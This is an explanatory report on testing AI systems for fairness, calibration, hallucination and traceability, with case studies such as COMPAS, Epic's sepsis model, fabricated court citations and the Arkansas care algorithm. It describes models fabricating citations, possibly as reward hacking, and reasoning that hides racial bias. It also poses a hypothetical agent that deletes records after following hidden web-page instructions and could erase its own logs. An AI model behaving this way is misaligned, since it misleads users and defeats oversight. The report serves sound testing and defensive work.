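| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
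| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

In both groups, 60% of the people the system flags go on to reoffend, and the system flags 60% of those who reoffend. Yet among people who don't reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no adjustment can make all three measures equal unless the system makes no false positives or catches no reoffenders.

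COMPAS still treats Black defendants badly when it wrongly flags 45% of those who do not reoffend, whatever the arithmetic behind that rate. The base rates are also doubtful, because new charges reflect policing as well as crime. But CSET goes too far when it concludes that the algorithm probably contributed to thousands of unjust decisions. One judge did admit that a COMPAS score had led to a harsher sentence, but error rates alone can't show how many other decisions would have been different without the score.

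A tester has to choose a measure before testing and should record the reason. Otherwise a developer can calculate the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the predictive value, then publish whichever looks best. The choice depends on whom a mistake harms. If a false positive puts somebody in jail, the false positive rate should probably come first. In cancer screening, a missed tumour usually does more harm than a second scan, so the false negative rate matters more. Predictive value matters to a judge who has to interpret a score, which is a question of calibration.

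### Testing each group separately

Disaggregated testing means calculating the chosen measure for each group. The result depends on several decisions that a summary figure does not show.

Testers need to know who belongs to which group, and often they don't. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) had race labels for police mugshots but only country of birth for its other photographs. It limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a reasonable substitute for race. This approach is sensible for a border agency but less useful to a police force in Detroit, where most Black people were not born in countries such as Ghana or Kenya.

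Groups also overlap, and the worst results may appear only where they do. Another of Grother's charts gives one algorithm's false match rates by age and sex within single countries. For one country the rates were roughly these:

| | Aged 20 to 35 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 660 |
| Women | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 150 |

Compared with young men, young women had about three times the error rate, the oldest men about five times, and women over 65 about 23 times. A tester who examined age and sex only separately would have underestimated the problem for older women.

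Tests before release have to measure each group's error rates at the threshold the system will use. NIST's demographic figures for false matches apply at a strict threshold, but an investigator who reviews the top few faces uses no threshold. The same algorithm could therefore pass NIST's test and still give police a misleading list. Setting a different threshold for each group can equalise one error rate, but then two people with the same score get different treatment. US law forbids employers to set different cut-off scores on employment tests by race or sex.

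Small groups are the most common practical difficulty. Suppose a system's false positive rate is 10% in one group and 15% in another. A tester needs about 680 people from each group whom the system should not flag to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. NIST divides its portraits by five regions, five age groups and two sexes, which makes 50 groups, so a test with 680 people in each would need 34,000 people. With 50 groups, two or three will look unusual by chance alone, so a surprising result needs a second test on new data.

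Finally, someone has to reach an overall judgment from the separate rates. NIST publishes several summaries, including the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes how such ratios can mislead when errors are rare. In a made-up example, algorithm X has false match rates of 1 in a million for one group and 1 in 100,000 for another, a ratio of ten. Algorithm Y has a rate of 1 in 10,000 for both, a ratio of one. Y looks fairer, but X has a lower false match rate for both groups. A report should therefore give the rates alongside any ratio.

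### Language models that screen job applicants

An employer that uses a language model to sort applications can't check every result the way face recognition testers can. A face match is either right or wrong, but nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. The employer can follow the people it hired and estimate how often a recommendation was right. It can't calculate the false negative rate, the share of good candidates the model turned away, which is usually what applicants care about.

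Researchers can test a model for bias by changing only the name on a CV. If the model scores the same CV differently for a typically Black name and a typically white one, qualifications can't explain the difference. In a 2025 study, *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues had five widely used models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower ones. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. A test that compared only Black with white applicants could have missed part of this bias, because Black women's higher scores would have offset Black men's lower ones.

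In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, also published in 2025, Karvonen and Marks report a different pattern. The models showed little bias when given simple prompts that told them not to discriminate. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. The models also inferred race from clues such as a candidate's college, and their written reasoning showed no sign of this.

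Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the sizes and even the directions of these gaps may no longer hold. The disagreement between the studies is more useful to a tester, because it shows how heavily results depended on the model, the prompt and the cut-off. A vendor's certificate that its model passed a name-swapping test is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform for a particular employer. The employer should repeat the test with its own job descriptions, prompts and shortlist size, and again whenever the vendor updates the model.

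Swapping the names on otherwise identical CVs shows whether a hiring model treats the names differently, but it misses bias that comes from other parts of a CV. A model that marks down every career break would pass this test and still reject more mothers. To catch that, an employer could give experienced recruiters a random sample of the applications the model rejected, without its scores, and compare how many good candidates they find in each group. Recruiters are biased too, so their judgments are not a definitive standard, but this is about the only way to learn about the applicants the model rejected.

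## Miscalibration and confident error

A judge given a risk score, or a doctor given a suggested diagnosis, has to decide how far to trust it. A well-calibrated system makes that easier, because its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

Accuracy is how often a system is right, and calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A system that is right 60% of the time with a stated confidence of 60% is mediocre but well calibrated. If a system is right 95% of the time but its stated confidence is always 100%, it is accurate but overconfident.

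Hallucination is fluent false output. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats it as one facet of miscalibration, but testers should distinguish the two, because a chatbot that invents a date and adds that it is guessing has hallucinated without being overconfident. Overreliance is a separate failure on the user's side. A doctor can rely too heavily on an answer by ignoring the well-calibrated "60% sure" that came with it.

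### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, compares confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a system gives 200 answers at two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
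|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10, so stated confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. All of that error comes from the answers with the highest stated confidence, which people are least likely to check.

A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be badly overconfident on some groups of cases. Suppose a diagnostic tool reports 80% confidence in each of 1,000 diagnoses and gets 800 right. If 900 of the patients have common diseases and the tool is right about 756 of them, it is right about only 44 of the 100 with rare diseases, even though it reports 80% confidence for them.

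A well-calibrated system can also be useless. If 5% of a hospital's patients develop an infection, a program that gives every patient a 5% risk has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero but doesn't identify which patients are at higher risk. Testers therefore measure how well a system separates high-risk from low-risk cases, often with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, since halving every score would leave it unchanged, so testers need both measures.

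### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 stays at the university's hospital and measured an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

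According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUROCs in outside tests of the model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. One likely reason for the variation is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so their suspicion could itself raise the score.

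An incident database would probably not have revealed the model's weakness, because one missed case of sepsis looks like any other late diagnosis.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different kind of model and can be retuned by each hospital on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare and MetroHealth. To compare the sites, they found the cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

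| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients reaching that score who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a reliable early score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the original. At the same four sites, the original had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, are also much more accurate than its figures for the original were.

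The meaning of a score still depends on the hospital. The scale runs from 0 to 100, so a doctor might read 35 as a 35% risk. At MetroHealth only 20% of the patients who reached 35 had sepsis, so that reading would considerably overestimate the risk. At Michigan the threshold was 14, and 13% of the patients who reached it had sepsis, so reading 14 as a 14% risk would have been about right. A hospital that copied MetroHealth's threshold could miss many patients whom a lower threshold would catch.

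The last row of the table also matters. The model can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out those who developed sepsis before then, which removed 30% of the cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of all sepsis patients, which is the figure a hospital manager would want.

False alarms remain common. To catch one case that begins within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The results also depend on whether the tester evaluates whole visits or individual scores. Michigan's AUROC is 0.82 when each visit counts as one case, but 0.75 when each score has to predict sepsis in the next four hours.

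All four health systems had retuned the model before using it, so the study can't show how the model would perform without retuning. It also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Fabricated citations in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal documents, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). About two-thirds are from the United States, where court records are easier to search. A separate British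 list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the fall mostly to better AI tools. That may be right, but late additions could erase a fall of this size, as they can in the AIID. Charlotin's database has gained about 1,620 cases since December 2025, while its quarterly counts for 2026, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, add up to 1,390. Charlotin therefore probably added more than 200 older cases this year.

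Courts rarely establish that somebody used AI. Charlotin's database includes decisions where the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions for cases where AI use was only alleged. In a copy from early May 2026, the 50 most recent entries list the AI tool as "Implied" in 42 cases and "Unidentified" in four. The other four name a product, which in three cases was a legal research tool rather than a general chatbot.

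Inferring AI use from a fictitious citation is usually reasonable, since few people invent a case with a plausible name and page number by hand, but the inference can be wrong. In December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief whose author denied using generative AI to write that section. The court did not determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a commercial tracker, not Charlotin's, still listed the case as an AI incident.

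*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people without a lawyer. In the May copy, such people account for 28 of the 50 most recent decisions and lawyers for 18. People without legal training are poorly placed to notice a fake, though many lawyers also failed to check.

Like the incident databases, these records don't include stated confidence levels, but the form of a citation conveys confidence. An invented case has party names, a court, a volume and a page number, as a real one does, with nothing to mark it as a guess.

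This also happens outside the courts. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed public reports of chatbots that had harmed the organisations running them. The most common problem was misinformation and fabrication, which occurred in more than a third of the incidents.

### Why language models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traces this behaviour to two stages of training.

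In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, but some facts follow no pattern, so it can't work them out from other facts. If it has never seen a person's birthday, the best it can do is spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, but if the model then writes down one date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors from this. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of the share the model never saw. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a calibrated model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if its training data is perfectly accurate.

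Developers could use post-training, which adjusts a model to give useful answers, to teach it to say "I don't know", but the scoring of most benchmarks discourages this. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, which is never worse than abstaining. Developers who choose the version with the best score will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

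A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If each error costs L points, a guess earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts L points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, answering raises its expected score only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is 1 point, 75% if it is 3, and 90% if it is 9. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

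### How often recent models guess

In a 2026 follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the same researchers tested four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They then added a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. The published scores imply the following shares of right and wrong answers, to within about a percentage point because of rounding.

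| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Claude Opus 4.5 gave about half as many correct answers as Gemini 3 Pro but made almost as few errors, because it abstained on a third of the questions. The safeguard cut GPT-5's errors by about two-thirds but also lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably welcome that trade, but GPT-5's score on an ordinary leaderboard would fall by seven points.

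When told how each answer would be scored, the models abstained more as the penalties rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by refusing every question.

Newer models have since replaced all four. Live in the Future reports spring 2026 figures from AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining, on the questions it failed to get right. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all questions correctly, so its wrong answers were 86% of the other 43%, or about 37% of the total. That is roughly two wrong answers for every three right ones, which is a lot for a model that could have abstained. Live in the Future miscalculates the ratio as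 1.5 wrong answers for every right one.

### Is scoring to blame?

Some researchers think hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that no language model can be right about every possible input. If so, developers can only manage the problem and warn users. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues, however, that a model can always abstain when it is unsure. Both claims can be true, because a model that cannot answer everything correctly can still make far fewer errors by answering fewer questions.

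Others put more of the blame on the people who rate answers during post-training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, so models learn to sound sure. If that is right, fixing the benchmarks would not be enough.

Search tools help, but they don't eliminate errors. The legal research tools mentioned earlier look up real documents before answering and still had error rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These results cast doubt on the traditional explanation that models lack knowledge, and that bigger models and better search tools will therefore solve the problem. Charlotin similarly calls hallucinations mostly a technical issue.

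Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate lack of knowledge from incentives as causes of fabricated citations. The experiments tested open models at several stages of training on questions about law, science and medicine, 900 in all. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations made post-trained models fabricate much more, but not the three original base models. Asking for longer answers without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

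These findings fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced. But if incentives were the main cause, fabrication should have risen most where the incentive was strongest, and it didn't. Naboulsi concludes that the reward explanation is possible but unproven, because a model that only follows the instruction to supply citations would behave the same way. The models tested were also much smaller than the leading ones. To settle the question, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes.

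Testers can look for this failure without waiting for that experiment. Whatever the cause, a test will show whether a model guesses when it should abstain if the test includes questions the model can't answer and counts errors separately from abstentions.

### Tests for confident error

A tester should calculate calibration separately for each kind of case, group of people and place of use, since an overall expected calibration error (ECE) can hide failures like the one with rare diseases. Comparing error rates between groups is a separate check. If a chatbot doesn't state its confidence, the tester can ask it for a percentage, or ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree.

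Each bin needs enough answers. If a perfectly calibrated system is right about 70% of the time and each bin has only 20 answers, chance alone will produce an expected calibration error (ECE) of around 0.08. The system will therefore look badly calibrated on small groups even when it isn't, so testers should use fewer, larger bins for them.

Naboulsi's question set is a good model for testing systems with unanswerable questions. A third of the questions ask for well-known works, a third for obscure but real ones, and a third for works that don't exist. To make sure that the last group had no answer, Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles and then screened out works with similar meanings. Without the real works, a system that refuses every question would get a perfect score. Testers should also run each question with and without a request for sources, since that request alone can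 change the result a lot.

Testers of a legal tool can check every citation against court records, and Free Law Project, the organisation that published Hicks's guide, offers free software for this. But checking that a case exists is not enough. In 21 of the 50 decisions in the May copy of Charlotin's database, a document misquoted or misdescribed an authority, and six of those decisions involved no invented authority. Someone also has to read a sample of the cited cases and compare them with the tool's descriptions.

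The penalty for a confident error should reflect the harm it does. If a clinic thinks that a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the tool should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, and the tester should deduct 9 points for each error. It's worth running the test both with and without this rule in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, and a tool that abstains only when told the penalty may still guess in ordinary use. The results should show right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a single score can't distinguish a system that lacks knowledge from one that guesses when unsure.

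Before a hospital switches on a sepsis model, it can run the model silently on its own patients and compare the scores with what happens to them. Doctors don't see alerts during this test, so the alerts can't affect the results. Researchers usually identify sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and alerts may prompt doctors to place those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

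The hospital should choose its own threshold, count the alerts its staff would receive, and include patients who never get a reliable score. This takes a lot of data. If 2.2% of patients develop sepsis, as they did at MetroHealth, a hospital needs about 9,000 visits to see 200 cases.

The same applies to other software built on a third-party model. Gao and colleagues found that developers often don't check pre-trained models adequately when choosing one, even though most are well aware of the risks. A law firm can test a research tool on questions its lawyers have already answered, including some for which they found no supporting case.

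## Poor traceability

When a law firm finds an invented case in one of its filings, it needs to know which tool produced the citation, which version was running, what the lawyer typed and who approved the filing. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct these details. It doesn't prevent the first error, but without it the firm can't tell which other filings have the same problem.

Traceability is easy to confuse with explainability, transparency and accountability. Suppose a state agency uses software to set home care hours, and a disabled woman gets a letter cutting hers from 40 a week to 25.

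| Property | Question | A good answer about the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | What produced this result? | Version 2.1 of the software, from her assessment on 3 May, approved by a named case manager |
| Explainability | Why did the system give this output? | It gave her fewer hours because her assessment says she can now eat unaided |
| Transparency | What does the agency disclose? | It publishes the formula and the results of its tests |
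| Accountability | Who answers for the result? | The agency's director, who must restore her hours if the cut was wrong |

A system can have one of these properties without the others. An operator that logs every version and input can trace a large neural network's output even if nobody can explain it. An agency can publish its formula but be unable to trace a decision because it never recorded which version it used. A company can accept blame and pay compensation without finding out what went wrong.

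Poor traceability lets errors continue because staff can't connect a complaint to its cause. It also leaves incident databases without the causes of failures, so developers at other organisations can't test for the same faults.

### The Arkansas home care algorithm

According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the state began using an algorithm in January 2016 to allocate home care under ARChoices, a programme for elderly and disabled people. Nurses had previously used their own judgement to allocate care. The algorithm calculated each person's hours of care from a questionnaire about their health and abilities.

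Many people immediately lost hours of care. Those who sued the state alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by one of their lawyers, reports that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts. The state replied that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism and that many people had gained hours.

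According to CSET, people complained, but neither the agency nor its vendor found anything wrong until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The inspection showed that the algorithm mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy and had miscalculated care for more than 19% of beneficiaries.

Nineteen percent of the programme's 8,000 people is about 1,500. The Markup (2020) reports only that the mistake lowered the hours of "hundreds of people". On either figure, the known errors did not affect most of the 4,000 people facing cuts, so the algorithm probably cut their hours by design. A traceable system would have let the agency quickly separate the people affected by errors from those whose hours were cut by design, and correct the errors while people argued about the policy.

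Accounts of the cause also differ. The Markup says the vendor that implemented the tool inadvertently failed to account for the two conditions. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), a summary of a workshop that included one of the recipients' lawyers, says that the underlying framework failed to identify the conditions and that the software also contained several coding errors. A tester in another state would want to know which is right, because a vendor's coding error might exist only in Arkansas, but a gap in the framework could affect every state that uses it.

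The AI Incident Database's record of the case can't settle this. It contains two reports, from The Verge and the ACLU, and lists the research network InterRAI as the developer but not the vendor that implemented the tool. The court's ruling doesn't settle it either. The judge banned the algorithm in May 2018 because the state had not given the public adequate notice, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The state then adopted a new rule with proper notice, and the court lifted the ban, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

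Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who designs such assessment systems, does not think most people need to understand the algorithm. "My washing machine isn't simple," he says in IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. His point about explainability is fair, but a repairer can look up a washing machine's known faults by its manufacturer and model number, and people in Arkansas had nothing equivalent. Fries also says that officials ignored advice to phase in the changes and let staff adjust the results.

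A right of appeal is not much help if the person hearing the appeal can't trace how the result was reached. When Idaho introduced a formula for a similar programme, some people's funds fell by as much as 42%. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. According to a lawyer for the recipients, officials hearing appeals would say they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result.

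Better records would have shortened the search in Arkansas, but an ordinary test might have made it unnecessary. Experts at the AI Now workshop thought testing the outputs at the start could have reduced the harm sooner in some of these benefits cases. Arkansas could have run the algorithm on the previous year's assessments and compared the change in hours for each diagnosis. A large fall among people with cerebral palsy whose needs had not changed would have stood out without anyone reading the code. Recipients say the state couldn't produce data on how many people had gained or lost hours, which suggests nobody made this comparison.

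According to the AI Incident Database's record, the algorithm's results also varied wildly after small changes in the input. A tester can check for this by changing one answer at a time.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Lawyers in Arkansas eventually got to examine the code, but the public has only conflicting accounts of the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the US-Israeli war that began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

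- **US officials**, in press reports described by Newsweek in "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026), blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.
- **Palantir** says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026).
- **Anthropic** makes the model Claude, which Maven reportedly used at the time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Next Web reported this in "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used..." (June 2026).
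- **The Pentagon** had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

These accounts could all be partly true. Software that works as intended can still recommend the wrong building if its intelligence is old, and a human can then approve the strike. To find out what happened, an investigator would need the date of the intelligence on the school, the software's output, any warnings and the names of those who received them, and the record of who approved the strike.

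The Pentagon may have the information needed to trace the decision, so its silence doesn't show that it can't. Amodei's answer is more informative because it means the model's supplier could not say how its customer had used the model. Developers of similar systems can still test whether their software warns users about old intelligence, but they can't know whether such a warning would have prevented this strike.

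### How often causes and responses become public

Arkansas and Minab are two prominent cases, but studies of whole databases also find few useful explanations. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that 48 had at least one report tagged by editors as a response. Only five of the tagged reports were official statements by the companies responsible, including Microsoft's blog post about its racist chatbot Tay and a security company's report on a robot that hit a 16-month-old boy. In all five, the company promised to improve but didn't say what it had learned or would do differently.

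Richards and colleagues found that incidents were less likely to have a tagged response when the company responsible was known. The same known organisation had both built and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Nobody knew the developer or the deployer in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response.

Most of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes, and the tagged "responses" came from victims, schools and legislators, so they don't show that anonymity makes companies more forthcoming. The study does show that knowing a company's name is not enough to find the cause. Richards and colleagues cite an analysis of the Tempe crash that identified 24 sources of risk. The analysis could be that specific because official investigators had published their reports.

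Many of the companies' comments that Richards and colleagues found also blamed others. After Epic's original sepsis model performed poorly, a spokesperson said customers could tailor it to their own practice. If so, an investigator would need each hospital's settings as well as the model's version.

Popchanovska and colleagues studied a much larger set of responses, using one news article for each of 9,705 entries in the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. A language model listed the actions reported in each article and sorted 6,893 entries into types of response. Investigation was the most common type, with 2,250 entries, or about a third. Denial appeared in only 3.3% to 4.4%, depending on the database.

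The study labels a third of the entries as having an investigation, but it can't show how many of those investigations found a cause. It records what an article reported, including promises, and does not check whether anyone carried them out. It also used the first article linked to each entry, which will often have appeared before an investigation finished. Relying on articles probably makes the low figure for denial an underestimate too, since a company that stays silent rarely generates one. Testers could still use the investigation label to find these entries and check which investigations later had their findings published.

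*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) looked for signs that organisations had basic controls in place. The researchers started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept 480 after removing older incidents, scams and other cases they considered irrelevant. They then used software to search the reports and other data, mostly by keyword, for evidence of monitoring, response and accountability.

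Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that more than 93% of the incidents lacked monitoring systems, response plans, accountability structures and communication protocols, though their own table gives slightly lower figures, from 90.6% to 92.7%. All these figures depend on what public reports mention. A journalist covering a car crash has no reason to mention that the carmaker has a response plan, so an article that doesn't mention one is very weak evidence that the carmaker lacks one. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing public documentation may reflect a limit of the reporting. They have also not compared their software's labels with expert judgements.

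Internal monitoring may well help, but the study's comparison of incidents by method of detection is also poor evidence for it. The study found at least partial compliance with the EU AI Act's monitoring rule in 87.5% of incidents detected by an organisation's own monitoring, compared with 5.3% of those detected by outsiders. But the software used the method of detection to decide whether monitoring existed, so much of this gap follows from the scoring rule. Only 24 of the 480 incidents were detected by internal monitoring.

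### A reconstruction exercise

A company can find out before release whether it is able to trace its own errors, although press reports can't show this. Someone outside the project team plants a known error in a test copy of the system. The team then receives an ordinary complaint and has a fixed time to trace it to the error.

For a home care system, the tester might make the software ignore a diabetes diagnosis. The complaint should contain only what a real complainant would know, such as a name, a date and the number of hours lost. Staff then have to find five things.

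| Item | What counts as finding it |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact release of the software and its settings on that date |
| Input | The answers that the software received, which may differ from those the nurse wrote down |
| Log | A dated entry for this calculation |
| Decision | The hours that the software calculated and the hours that the agency granted |
| Responsible person | Who approved the result, and who has the authority to correct it |

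The tester should then ask for a list of everyone else affected by the same error. This is the most valuable part of the exercise, because an agency that fixes the error only for people who complain will leave most of the harm unrepaired.

The time limit should depend on how quickly the error does harm. A hospital might allow an hour for a wrong drug dose, while a day might be reasonable for an error in home care, which a person may need to get out of bed. Legal deadlines are usually too generous. The EU AI Act's ten-day deadline for reporting a death, for instance, is meant for notifying the authorities rather than protecting the next patient.

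The tester should plant several errors with different sources, for example by changing a setting, corrupting an input or running an old version. Some complaints should involve a correct decision, since staff who expect an error may otherwise "find" one that isn't there. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, so a team should repeat the exercise after major changes and record the results.

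The tester can also plant an error without sending a complaint, to see whether anyone notices. Automated monitoring will miss some errors. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, reports from people, rather than automated monitors, revealed 38.3% of incidents. A company therefore needs to test both its alarms and the route from a customer's complaint to an engineer.

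The exercise works best for errors that are visible in the logs, such as a changed setting. If the AI Now Institute is right, the Arkansas framework was faulty partly because it didn't properly account for two medical conditions. Staff would have found the right version and input in the logs, but both would have looked normal. They would also have had to compare outcomes between diagnoses to find the fault, so the exercise can't replace tests of the system itself.

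### What agents need to log

An agent may take hundreds of steps between a request and a harmful action, so a log of only the first input and the final output is not enough to trace the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for investigating such cases. According to a summary by Sidhu and colleagues, the framework divides possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and specifies the activity logs and system information that investigators need to tell which ones apply.

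Suppose an agent deletes a company's customer records. Each type of cause would require different evidence.

| Type of cause | Possible explanation | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The model's training made it too willing to delete files | Model version, and the developer's documentation of its training |
| Contextual factor | A web page contained hidden instructions, or somebody had given the agent too much access | Everything that the agent read, its tools, and its permissions at each step |
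| Cognitive error | The agent took "clear the test data" to mean all data | The full request, and each action with its result |

The agent's written reasoning can help with the last of these, but it isn't a reliable account of the cause. In the hiring tests described earlier, models' reasoning showed no sign of the racial bias in their decisions. A record of actions is stronger evidence if the agent can't alter it. Logs should therefore be kept on a system the agent can't write to, since an agent that can delete a server can also delete the logs stored there.

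Investigators also need organisational records. Sidhu and colleagues recommend documenting changes made after release, safeguards, assumptions about risk, and how people approve decisions. Without this documentation, an investigator may find that an agent had permission to delete records, but not who gave that permission or why. Tracing is even harder when several agents work together, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that agents' existing memory systems may not be adequate for an investigation.

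### Legal requirements and privacy

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26). Providers must also monitor their systems after release and collect performance data (Article 72).

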